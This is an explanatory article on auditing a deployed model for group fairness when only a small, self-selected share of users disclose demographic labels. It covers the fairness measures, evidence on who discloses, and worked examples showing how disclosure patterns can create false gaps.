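# Auditing a deployed model for group fairness with a small voluntary sample of demographic labels

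## What does a fairness audit with few demographic labels measure?

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model treats demographic groups differently. The auditor divides the people the model has judged into groups by race, sex, disability or another characteristic, and compares the same statistic across the groups. McCullough and Villeneuve's *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* gives the example of a company whose software screens résumés and flags the strongest. The company asks applicants for their demographic details and checks whether the software flagged white men's résumés more often than other applicants'. If it did, the company might adjust, retrain or stop using the software.

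The sorting step needs a demographic label for each person. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), most institutions that run audits do not have a complete set. An online platform may run a model on all its users but know the race or disability of only the small share who volunteered it in a survey or on a profile page. The platform wants to compare groups among all its users, but it can only compare them among these volunteers, who may differ from the rest.

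### Group fairness and its measures

These comparisons assess group fairness, which requires a model to perform similarly across groups (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*). The protected attribute, written A, defines the groups. A rival standard, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar decisions. It needs no group labels, but someone must define what makes two people similar. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as difficult and dependent on the setting.

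The symbol Ŷ (pronounced "Y-hat") is the model's decision about a person, which is 1 if the model selects the person, for example for a loan or an interview, and 0 if it does not. Y is the true outcome, for example 1 if a borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) is the share of group a that the model selects. A share of this kind is a group rate, and a gap is the difference between two group rates.

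| Group rate | Formula | In words | Needs Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) | Share of the group that the model selects | No |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) | Among members with a positive true outcome, the share that the model selects | Yes |
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) | Among members with a negative true outcome, the share that the model selects | Yes |
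| Precision | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) | Among members whom the model selects, the share with a positive true outcome | Yes, for selected people |

A model satisfies demographic parity when its selection rates are equal across groups, equal opportunity when its true positive rates are equal, and equalized odds when both its true positive rates and its false positive rates are equal. It satisfies predictive parity when its precision is equal, so that a positive prediction has the same meaning in every group, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) puts it. With more than two groups, Tomar subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest.

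Some auditors divide one group's rate by another's. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around the lending industry for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that lenders in the United States commonly compute this "adverse impact ratio". A rule of thumb in American employment practice treats a selection rate at or below about four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. The choice between a gap and a ratio can change how serious a disparity looks. Selection rates of 20% and 16% differ by 4 percentage points, and rates of 2% and 1.6% differ by only 0.4 points, but the ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

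Which rate to compare depends on the harm the auditor is concerned about. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) lists questions for auditors. One is whether an employer hires applicants of colour and white applicants at similar rates, which is a question about selection rates. Another is whether a plagiarism detector wrongly flags students who speak English as a second language more often than other students, which is a question about false positive rates.

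Fairness measures can disagree about the same model. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage applicants include 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 newcomers to the workforce. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, as do a tenth of the newcomers. If the bank's model selects 70% of the people who will repay and 30% of those who will not in both groups, equalized odds hold exactly. Yet the model selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the newcomers, and its precision is 54% for the first group and 21% for the second. A different model could select 30% of each group, including 70% of those who will repay, but its false positive rate would be 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for newcomers.

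The arithmetic behind the conflict is short. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. Then

selection rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates can be equal only if their base rates are also equal, or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case the model does no better than chance. A finding of "no gap" therefore means little unless the auditor names the measure. Gaps can also change over the years a model is in use. According to *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, a change in the groups' base rates alone can open a gap in precision while leaving true and false positive rates unchanged.

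Demographic parity needs only Ŷ, which the organisation always has. Bargh and colleagues give this as the reason why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. But it ignores whether the people selected were suitable. The other measures take suitability into account, but they need Y, which is often missing for people the model rejected. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a situation known as selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an auditor who computes true positive rates only among accepted applicants will always find a gap of zero. Everyone in that sample has Ŷ = 1, so the rate is 100% in each group. Precision avoids this problem because it uses only selected people. An organisation can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions from a second model, but the measured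 gap then depends on how often the first model rejects each group and how inaccurate the second model's predictions are for the people rejected.

Even when Y is recorded, it may be unreliable. Repayment is a fact about the borrower, but "was a good hire" may reflect a manager's prejudices. Computing an error rate against that label means treating those prejudices as truth.

### What the auditor has to work with

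An offline audit analyses decisions that the model has already made and logged, and changes nothing for users. An online test would show some users a different version of the model and compare the results. The log has one row per user, containing the decision Ŷ and usage records, such as the age of the account and how often the person signs in. Some rows also contain Y. The protected attribute A appears only in the rows of disclosers, the users who voluntarily stated it. R is 1 for disclosers and 0 for non-disclosers.

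These columns may be stored separately. At LinkedIn, the product team holds the member identifiers, model scores and outcomes, while a separate team holds the demographic data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an encrypted procedure that joins the two datasets and releases only group-level statistics.

Medical audits often lack outcome labels rather than demographic ones. In the setting that Gao and Gronsbell study, the auditor knows every patient's protected attribute but the true outcome of only a few, since labelling a single hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes. Their method assumes that the investigator picks the records to label at random, so the labelled patients are representative of the rest. That assumption fails when a platform's users choose for themselves whether to disclose their demographics.

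What the auditor can compute directly is therefore

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a, R = 1),

the selection rate among the disclosers of group a. The quantity of interest is P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a), the rate for the whole group. The same substitution affects every other measure, and the error rates thin the data further, because they can use only people for whom both A and Y are on record.

### Why labels are scarce

Much of the evidence on this point comes from interviews. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, nearly all of whom described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Almost all the companies that collected their own data had users' age and gender. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias.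 One product manager at a social media company said colleagues asked "Where's race?" about every assessment.

Often the organisation has never asked people for their demographic data. Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that their lawyers worried about uncovering discrimination without a plan to fix it, which could expose the company to lawsuits. They also said managers feared that asking for users' race would look bad when the public already distrusted the company. American lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are mostly barred from collecting it for other credit. Black and colleagues suggest that the industry's reluctance to collect the data may come partly from the law, which requires lenders that do collect it to test for discrimination. One engineer they interviewed reported that firms tested mostly for race and sex, and had little interest in working out how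 to test for other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied.

When an organisation asks people for demographic information, many decline. One participant in the study by Andrus and colleagues described response rates to optional surveys in American finance as incredibly low. When a social media team asked its users about sharing more demographic information, they were suspicious and asked what the platform would then stop showing them. Job applicants may conceal their gender when they apply in a field dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) concludes that self-reports probably give the most accurate labels but can also give the sparsest data.

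Demographic labels are also scarce for legal reasons. European privacy law gives special protection to attributes such as race and religion, and legal teams tend to avoid collecting them out of caution.

### Sampling error, selection bias and ill-fitting labels

Suppose that an audit of disclosers reports a gap of three percentage points. The model may have produced it. So may the data, and in more than one way:

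reported gap = true gap + label error + selection bias + sampling error.

Sampling error is chance variation in the measured group rates, which would have been slightly different if a slightly different set of users had happened to disclose. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The error is usually largest for the smallest group, which is often the group the audit is meant to protect.

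Selection bias arises because people who disclose their demographics differ from those who don't, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which concerns job applicants who "donate" their protected attributes so that others can monitor hiring systems, distinguishes three cases. The decision to donate might be unrelated to anything about the applicant, which the paper calls nearly impossible. It might depend only on things the auditor can see, such as education. Or it might depend on the protected attribute itself, as when members of a minority are less willing to reveal that they belong to it. An auditor can adjust for differences in education, but it is much harder to correct for a tendency that the records don't capture. Osoba and colleagues criticize LinkedIn's voluntary survey for having too few responses and for relying on self-selected respondents,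 and collecting more responses would fix only the first problem.

Label error is a mismatch between the recorded category and the person, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Sometimes the entry is false, but perhaps more often the form is at fault. A survey that offers only "male" and "female" hides any bias against non-binary applicants because the data cannot identify them. Longer lists can also be ambiguous. The product manager who spoke of the missing race data worked with four gender options, including "custom" and "unknown". The manager warned that "custom" did not mean non-binary, and that "unknown" covered both people who had refused to answer and people who had never given an answer. Even an accurate self-description can be the wrong label for an audit. If users of a platform treat one another according to the race they perceive, the audit needs perceived race, which may differ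 from the race a person would state.

The margin of error usually reported with a survey result covers only sampling error. A large voluntary sample can therefore have a very small margin of error and still give a wrong estimate.

### An invented platform with a million users

A worked example helps to keep these errors apart. Imagine a platform with 1,000,000 users, of whom 80% belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2. Its model selects some users for a benefit, say a place on a list that recruiters see. It selects 20% of each group:

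| | Users | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800,000 | 160,000 | 20% |
| Group 2 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% |

The true gap in selection rates is zero, so the model satisfies demographic parity. Calculating this gap requires Ŷ but not the actual outcomes, so missing outcomes do not affect the example. The example assumes that every demographic label is correct.

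About 60,000 of the one million users (6%) state their group, which is close to the share LinkedIn reports for its American members. The platform's auditor has the log of all one million decisions and can see that the model selected 200,000 people. However, the auditor does not know the groups of the other 940,000 users and cannot tell from the log that the true gap is zero. The gap among the 60,000 who disclosed may also be near zero, depending on which users chose to disclose.

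## Who chooses to disclose, and what changes their choice?

Disclosure rates vary widely between organisations, and some are far above LinkedIn's 6%. DCI Consulting, which advises employers, found that on average 22% of employees had completed a voluntary disability form, and that the rate was lower in larger companies. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences found that applicants for federal jobs attached demographic information to 59.3% of the applications they submitted between October 2016 and January 2017. That figure counts applications rather than people, so those who applied for more jobs have more influence on it.

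An auditor cannot tell from these rates whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) write in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that different types of LinkedIn members have different reasons for answering or ignoring the survey. To find out how the two groups differ, an auditor needs some information about the people who didn't answer. Mortgage lenders have this information because they record a decision on every application, and medical researchers can sometimes find the missing labels in another dataset.

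### Silence and outcomes

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, analysed 11 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Although lenders must ask for race and ethnicity, 11.9% of the applications had neither on record. Lenders denied just over 10% of non-Hispanic White applicants. The denial rate for applicants with no recorded race or ethnicity was 4.9 percentage points higher. The gap was the same for Hispanic applicants and about twice as large for Black applicants.

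Credit risk explains little of this excess. After Lewis-Faupel and Tenev adjusted for credit score, debt relative to income and loan size relative to the property's value, it was still 3.9 points. It fell to 2.0 points when they also compared applicants at the same lender, so about half of the 3.9 points reflects which lenders these people went to. But those who got a loan paid an interest rate about a tenth of a percentage point lower than White borrowers did. The applicants who did not disclose are probably a mixture of groups, though an auditor might guess from the denials that they were mostly Hispanic and make a different guess from the interest rates.

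Meehan and Park (2025) found the same pattern over a longer period in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, which covers more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They studied four ways an application can fail: the applicant leaves it incomplete, withdraws it, is turned down, or rejects the loan on offer. Applicants who did not disclose their race faced elevated risks after adjustment for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood.

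A clinic cannot tell from its own records which groups are more likely to have missing race and ethnicity data, but researchers can sometimes find out by linking those records to another source. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to the answers that they or their households had given the Census Bureau. The medical records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients overall. Based on the census labels, the share was 17.7% among White patients, 35.2% among Asian patients and 39.1% among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

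Whether a patient's race was recorded was also related to health, more strongly in some groups than in others. Among White patients whose race was missing from the medical record, 7.1% had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, compared with 12.4% of patients whom clinics had recorded as White. Among Pacific Islanders, the figures were 13.0% and 13.7%. Leaving out the unlabelled patients therefore makes diabetes look more common among White patients than it is, and narrows the apparent difference between White patients and Pacific Islanders. Ouyang and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 percentage points using the clinics' labels and 5.5 points using the census labels, although part of that change came from patients whose two labels disagreed.

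One plausible explanation is that people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed and to fill in a form. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their diagnosis rates reflect how often people seek care more than how many are ill. The patients without labels were also somewhat younger. An online platform could easily have the same problem, since its most active users see more survey invitations and may also get better results from its model.

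Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, argue that protected groups are more reluctant to give information that could be used against them. Some evidence is consistent with this. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* describes a registry of children with arthritis in which 29% of patients at six centres had no recorded race. Patients whose race staff later filled in were more often Hispanic or of "other" race than those already labelled. But it is unclear how many of these families had been reluctant to disclose and how many had never been asked.

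A health survey in South Carolina comes closer to measuring reluctance, because interviewers offered everyone the same six questions about how others react to their race. *Who declines to respond to the reactions to race module?* reports that 21.7% of Hispanic respondents declined these questions, compared with 16.2% of Black and 14.5% of White respondents. The gap between age groups was larger, with 22.1% of those under 35 declining and 9.5% of those aged 65 or over. The survey had already recorded these people's race, so they were declining to discuss it rather than to state it.

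### Blanks that nobody chose

Some labels are missing because staff never asked for them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) found that hundreds of Bank of America loan officers had not asked mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex between 2016 and late 2020, and had falsely recorded that the applicants chose not to answer. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, the bank discovered the problem after a customer complained. A review found 113 loan officers who had recorded all their applicants as declining in the first three months of 2020, and a wider search found another 290. The period overlaps with the data that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev used, so some of the applicants in their data who gave no answer may never have been asked.

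On Maryland's health insurance marketplace, where residents enrol in private plans and public programmes, about 35% of applicants skipped the optional question on race or chose "other", according to Lane's *Race & Ethnicity Data* (2023). Among applicants helped by a broker, the share was 78%. The Commonwealth Fund's *State-Based Marketplaces Can Improve Race and Ethnicity Data Collection* notes that some brokers play down the question or skip it.

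Database codes often hide these differences. About 15% of emergency care records in England lack a valid ethnicity, and *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* attributes most of them to the entries "not known" and "not stated", which the system accepts as valid. A platform can easily log who saw the invitation, who opened it and who declined, so that the auditor can separate refusals from invitations that never arrived. This matters because a decision to decline may depend on race or past treatment, while the reasons someone never saw the invitation probably lie in the usage records, which the auditor has for everybody.

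### Changing the question

In 2021, New York's health insurance marketplace tried to get more applicants to answer its question on race, which roughly 40% had been skipping. *New York State of Health Pilot* (Planalp, 2021) describes three changes that one health plan and one enrolment organisation tested together. Staff received training on why the data mattered. They also read out a new script that explained what the state would do with the answers before saying that answering was optional, whereas the old text had opened by saying it was optional. Applicants could no longer leave the question blank, but they could reply "don't know" or "choose not to answer".

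In the pilot, the share of people who gave their race rose from 44.0% to 64.0%. At the other enrolment organisations, which kept the old procedure, it rose from 48.8% to 49.7%. The response rate to a separate question on Hispanic ethnicity rose by 8 points in the pilot and fell by 1.4 points elsewhere. The state did not choose the pilot organisations at random, and the pandemic complicated the comparison, but a rise of 20 points against 0.9 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is not known which of the three changes caused the increase. New York later revised the form for everyone and added more categories, and the Commonwealth Fund reports that the percentage of enrollees with missing race or ethnicity fell by 45%.

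A higher response rate does not necessarily remove selection bias, and data from Maryland suggest that a new form can raise response rates more in some groups than in others. From April 2022, the state's form required an answer, offered "prefer not to say", explained the purpose and listed more categories. Lane compared enrolment data from before and after the change and found that the response rate rose by nearly 10% among people who said they were Hispanic, but by only 3% to 4% among those who said they were not. Enrolment may also have changed over those twenty months, so the form may not be the only cause.

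The choice of answer options can also change which group people report belonging to, without affecting how many answer. *Examining the Impact of Question Construction on Reporting of Sexual Identity* reports an experiment that gave young adults either a short or a long list of sexual identities. Hardly anyone skipped either version. Of those given the long list, 12% picked an option that the short one lacked, such as "queer" or "pansexual". The share of women who called themselves gay or lesbian was 2.1% with the long list and 6.6% with the short one. Two audits of the same users could therefore compare quite different groups of "lesbian women" if they offered different lists.

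### What job seekers say they would accept

None of these studies concerned people whom an organisation had asked to help audit an algorithm. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) asked job seekers in European countries about a hypothetical request of this kind. The scheme would collect sensitive data from candidates after hiring had finished and use it to test automated hiring systems for bias. One version would split each person's encrypted data between organisations so that none could read it alone.

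He and colleagues recruited 833 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 795 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. Participants first went through an illustrated introduction to hiring algorithms, bias and data protection, and had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing. Each then made five choices between two versions of the scheme, with "none of these" as a third option. The versions differed in seven features, such as the payment and where the data would be stored. This method, choice-based conjoint analysis, comes from market research and is used to infer what people care about from what they pick.

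From the choices, a statistical model estimates how much each person values each version of a feature. The weight of a feature is the distance between its best-liked and least-liked version, as a share of the same distances added up over all seven features:

weight of a feature = (highest value − lowest value) ÷ (sum of these differences over all features).

Participants also ranked the seven features directly and rated how acceptable they found most versions, from −3 to +3. He and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

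| Feature | Lowest-rated version | Highest-rated version | Weight in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 | 23.6% |
| Storage | Commercial company: 57 | Research centre: 77 | 20.3% |
| Goal of the hiring system | Treat similar individuals similarly: 69 | Select the most qualified: 79 | 19.2% |
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76 | The same, split between organisations: 86 | 15.1% |
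| Data requested | Demographics only: 67 | Demographics, hiring decisions and qualifications: 75 | 10.8% |
| Who monitors | Companies that build hiring systems: 64 | Auditors and regulators: 74 | 6.0% |
| Use of the data | Testing only: 72 | Testing and development: 79 | 5.0% |

A score of 40 for the unpaid scheme means that the average participant was slightly below neutral about it, not that 40% would have taken part. Likewise, a score of 80 does not imply a disclosure rate of 80%.

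When participants ranked the features directly, they put privacy protection first (a weight of 19.1%) and the type of data second (17.6%). Payment received 7.8%, a third of its weight in the choices. He and colleagues suggest that people think of privacy when they judge features in the abstract, but turn to the benefits once they can see exactly how a scheme would protect them. They also suggest that participants relied on quick intuition when choosing and on deliberate thought when ranking.

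The range of options the researchers offered may explain part of the gap between participants' stated priorities and their choices. Payment ran from nothing to five dollars, but every scheme included anonymisation and encryption, so participants never had to choose between strong protection and none. Privacy would probably have mattered more in their choices if one version had been unencrypted. Both sets of answers can be sincere, because a person may care most about privacy and still let the money decide between two schemes that are both reasonably safe.

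Surprisingly, participants preferred the schemes that asked for more data and used it more widely. He and colleagues think participants saw these schemes as more likely to make hiring fairer. That is plausible, but the participants had just had a lesson on how donated data exposes bias. Most users of a real platform would get a line or two of explanation and could ignore it.

Groups rated the schemes differently, which could affect who ends up in the sample. Non-white participants rated basic protection (anonymisation and encryption) 80 on average, compared with 74 among white participants. They were also more accepting of commercial storage (61 versus 54). This runs against the idea that minorities are generally more guarded, at least when the stated purpose is to detect discrimination. The effect of payment depended on age. Participants under 45 rated the unpaid scheme 39 and the five-dollar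 one 81, while older participants rated them 46 and 74. A gift card might therefore bring in more people but also make the sample younger. He and colleagues recommend moderate payments, partly because large ones could fill a sample with people who came for the money and could put pressure on those who need it.

There are good reasons to doubt that real users would behave like this panel. Its members had already chosen to answer questions for money, and the five-dollar card was worth about twice the €2 they earned for the whole survey. Because the initial sample was mostly white, the researchers added 300 non-white participants, so the panel's non-white share doesn't show who would volunteer unprompted. The strongest reason is that the results list an ethnicity for 794 of the 795 participants, so the study included almost none of the non-disclosers whom an auditor most needs to understand.

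Even the choices that He and colleagues used to infer "revealed" preferences were hypothetical, and nobody shared any data as a result. They cite an experiment by Berke and colleagues with American Amazon customers, in which payment affected real decisions to share data more than hypothetical ones. The direction of the payment effect is therefore fairly credible, but the ratings can't be used to forecast a disclosure rate.

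### Before or after the decision

Some organisations try to ease applicants' fear of discrimination by hiding their answers from decision-makers. American federal contractors must use an official form to invite job applicants to say whether they have a disability, according to Goldstein's *Disability Self-Identification Form Approved for Use by Federal Contractors Through July 2029*. OFCCP's *Form CC-305* promises applicants that "no one who makes hiring decisions will see" their answer. When Apple tested whether its digital identity cards worked equally well for everyone, it instead told users plainly what they would be sharing, collected data only from those who opted in and limited storage to 90 days, according to the Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*. Such promises work only on people who believe them, and trust may differ between groups.

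The scheme in the survey by He and colleagues avoids the fear by waiting until hiring is over, but by then candidates know whether they got the job. A rejected candidate who suspects discrimination may be eager to contribute, while another may want nothing more to do with the company. If either reaction is common, the decision Ŷ affects who discloses, and the sample contains too many or too few rejected candidates. The survey could not detect this effect because its employer was imaginary and had not hired or rejected anyone. Experience may matter, though, since participants who had faced discrimination in job applications gave less weight to privacy protection when choosing between schemes.

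Asking people for their demographic information before a decision prevents the decision from influencing their answer, but disclosure and the decision can still be related. Mortgage lenders ask for race on the application, yet applicants with no race on record still had a higher denial rate. Something else, perhaps the choice of lender or how people applied, was related to both disclosure and denial.

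The invented platform repeatedly makes decisions about users and invites them to disclose their group, so its decisions can affect who discloses later. Suppose the invitation appears when users sign in. People on the recruiters' list receive messages, sign in more often to read them, and so see the invitation more often. They could end up over-represented among the 60,000 disclosers even if they have no particular interest in fairness. The platform could instead ask at registration, before the model has scored the user, but new users have had little time to decide whether they trust the platform, and its million existing users have already registered. It can, however, store the date of every answer and every decision, so that the auditor can see which disclosers answered before the model first selected them and which answered afterwards.

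## How does self-selection distort a measured gap?

If people on the recruiters' list on the invented platform see the invitation to disclose more often than other users, selected people will be overrepresented among those who disclose. Whether this distorts the measured gap depends on whether they are overrepresented to the same extent in both groups.

### Three kinds of missing label

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard names for the three cases that *Co-designing for Compliance* distinguishes. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) defines them in plain terms, and the definitions also apply to a protected attribute that only some users have stated.

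Labels are missing completely at random if disclosure is unrelated to anything about the user. A platform that invited a random 6% of its users and got an answer from all of them would have labels of this kind. Labels are missing at random if disclosure depends on things the log holds for everybody, such as the decision or the age of the account, but does not depend on the group among users whose records are the same. With X for the usage records, the condition is

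P(R = 1 ∣ A, Ŷ, X) = P(R = 1 ∣ Ŷ, X).

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because labels can meet this condition even when users who disclose differ greatly from those who don't. Labels are missing not at random if, among users with identical records, one group is more likely to disclose than another.

An auditor can often rule out the "completely at random" case by finding that disclosers and non-disclosers differ in the log. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested three datasets with missing entries, including one on census incomes and one on criminal defendants, and rejected the "completely at random" assumption for all three. They also found that common fairness software either drops incomplete rows or stops with an error, so published results often describe only the complete rows. No test on the observed data can distinguish "at random" from "not at random", because the distinction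 depends on the missing labels. Hughes and colleagues advise relying on knowledge of the subject instead.

Rubin's terms help show whether the records can explain why labels are missing. But an auditor who simply compares selection rates among people who disclosed their group needs to know whether disclosure is related to the decision within a group.

### The disclosure ratio

Take one group and write s for its true selection rate. Let d₁ be the share of its selected members who disclose, and d₀ the share of its unselected members who do. In a group of N people, N × s × d₁ selected members disclose, and so do N × (1 − s) × d₀ unselected members. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds of selection among disclosers:

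observed odds = s ÷ (1 − s) × d₁ ÷ d₀ = true odds × disclosure ratio.

Odds are another way of writing a rate. A selection rate of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to the rate. The disclosure ratio is d₁ ÷ d₀. The group's size cancels out. Its general willingness to disclose also cancels out, because doubling both d₁ and d₀ leaves the ratio unchanged.

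If disclosure depends only on the protected attribute, it doesn't bias any group's selection rate. Suppose that 6% of group 1 and 3% of group 2 disclose, whatever the model decided about them. The auditor then has 48,000 labels from group 1 and 6,000 from group 2, and sees a selection rate of about 20% in each. But group 2 makes up only 11% of the disclosers and 20% of the users, so any figure that pools the groups gives group 1 too much weight. Group 2's rate also has more sampling error than it would with the 12,000 labels that a 6% disclosure rate would give.

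This seems to contradict the appendix to *Co-designing for Compliance*, which treats dependence on the protected attribute as the hardest case. The warning is right for some of the paper's measures, such as the gap between a group's share of the top-ranked candidates and its share of all candidates. If group 2 supplies 20% of the candidates and 10% of the top ranks, the shortfall is 10 points. If its members donate their data at half the rate of group 1, the donors show shares of 11.1% and 5.3%, a shortfall of 5.8 points. Dependence on the attribute alone does not distort demographic parity or equal opportunity, which the paper also lists. *Co-designing for Compliance* notes in its main text that donation may also be related to hiring outcomes, which would be more dangerous.

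Labels that are missing at random can still give biased rates. If disclosure depends only on the decision, the labels meet Rubin's definition of missing at random, because the log records every decision. But such disclosure changes d₁ ÷ d₀, which biases the observed rate unless the auditor corrects for it.

Disclosure can be related to the model's decision even if no user knows what the model decided. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, study datasets that lack rows because of past decisions, such as a lender's records with no data on the people it refused. They show that group selection rates and error rates computed from the remaining rows do not approach the true rates, however many rows there are. This happens because the same features, such as income, influence both the model's prediction and whether the person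 is in the data. On a platform, how often people use it could similarly influence both the model's decision about them and whether they disclose their group.

### A false gap of seven points

Now suppose 9% of selected members of group 2 disclose their demographics, compared with 6% of everyone else. This could happen if a professional association for group 2 urges members who reach the recruiters' list to complete their profiles.

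| | Selected | Not selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, all users | 160,000 | 640,000 | 20.0% |
| Group 1, disclosers | 9,600 | 38,400 | 20.0% |
| Group 2, all users | 40,000 | 160,000 | 20.0% |
| Group 2, disclosers | 3,600 | 9,600 | 27.3% |

The disclosure ratio in group 2 is 1.5, so the measured odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a rate of 27.3%. The auditor finds a gap of 7.3 percentage points in favour of group 2. The true gap is zero, far outside the standard 95% interval of 7.3 plus or minus 0.8 points, which treats the disclosers as a random sample.

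The auditor can see from the log that the model selected 20% of all users but 21.6% of the disclosers, which is a warning sign. Overall, 6.6% of selected users disclosed, compared with 6.0% of the others, so the disclosure ratio is 1.1. But the auditor cannot see that this comes from a ratio of 1.5 in group 2 and 1.0 in group 1.

Suppose the auditor assumes that the ratio is 1.1 in both groups. Dividing the observed odds by 1.1 gives selection rates of 18.5% for group 1 and 25.4% for group 2, so the gap is still 6.9 points. A platform whose model favoured group 2 by 6.9 points, and whose users disclosed according to the decision alone, could produce the same log and the same 61,200 answers. Labels on that platform would be missing at random, whereas in the example they are not. An auditor could tell the two cases apart only by knowing the size of group 2 from another source, since the group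 would have about 214,500 members on that platform instead of 200,000.

### When both groups respond alike

If both groups had a true selection rate of 20% and a disclosure ratio of 1.5, both would appear to have a rate of 27.3%, and the measured gap would correctly be zero. When the true rates differ, equal disclosure ratios can still distort the gap. True rates of 20% and 10% would appear as 27.3% and 14.3%, so a gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 13. The odds ratio, which is one group's odds of selection divided by the other's, would be 2.25 for both the true and the measured rates.

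This is an old result in medical statistics. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, show that incomplete records still give the right odds ratio in large samples if the chance of a complete record is one factor that depends on the group multiplied by another that depends on the outcome. For an audit, the condition is that

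P(R = 1 ∣ A, Ŷ) = g(A) × h(Ŷ).

Self-selection does not distort the odds ratio between groups if being selected by the model multiplies the disclosure rate by the same amount in every group. This holds even if groups differ in their willingness to disclose and selected people disclose more than others. Medical researchers rely on the same property when they recruit a larger share of sick people than of healthy ones. An auditor who thinks the condition is plausible could report the odds ratio beside the gap.

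However, many models make their decision by applying a cut-off to a score, and disclosure may depend more on the score than on the decision. Hughes and colleagues warn that the odds ratio is then no longer protected from bias. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* finds that this bias is very small when the score is only weakly related to missingness, and that it grows as the relationship strengthens and as more data are missing.

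This can happen even when the groups behave the same way. Suppose that in both groups, 4% of users with low scores disclose their demographics and 8% of everyone else does, including people who narrowly miss the cut-off. Suppose also that the model selects 20% of each group.

| | Low score | Near miss | Selected | Selection rate among disclosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate | 4% | 8% | 8% | |
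| Group 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 28.6% |

A gap of 6.3 points appears because the unselected people in group 2 mostly have low scores and so rarely disclose. The log covers everyone, so an auditor can check for this by comparing disclosure rates across the whole range of scores. If disclosure rises steadily with the score, equal behaviour in the two groups does not make the gap or the odds ratio reliable.

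### Error rates and precision

The same derivation works for the other group rates if the auditor first restricts it to the people each rate describes. For the true positive rate these are the members of the group with a positive true outcome, and the disclosure ratio becomes

P(R = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, Y = 1, A = a) ÷ P(R = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 0, Y = 1, A = a).

The measured rate is right when this ratio is 1. Goel and colleagues express the same condition as independence between the model's prediction and whether the data are missing, given the group and the true outcome.

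| Group rate | Within the group, disclosure must be unrelated to |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | the decision |
| True positive rate | the decision, among people with Y = 1 |
| False positive rate | the decision, among people with Y = 0 |
| Precision | the true outcome, among selected people |

Self-selection can distort one rate and leave another accurate. For example, suppose a group has equal numbers of people who will and will not repay a loan, and a lender selects 70% of those who will and 30% of those who will not. Of those who will repay, 8% disclose their group, compared with 4% of the rest, whatever the lender's decision. Both error rates among the disclosers then match those of the whole group. But the selection rate among disclosers is 57% rather than the true 50%, and precision is 82% rather than 70%. An audit of equalized odds could therefore be sound even if an audit of demographic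 parity using the same labels was not.

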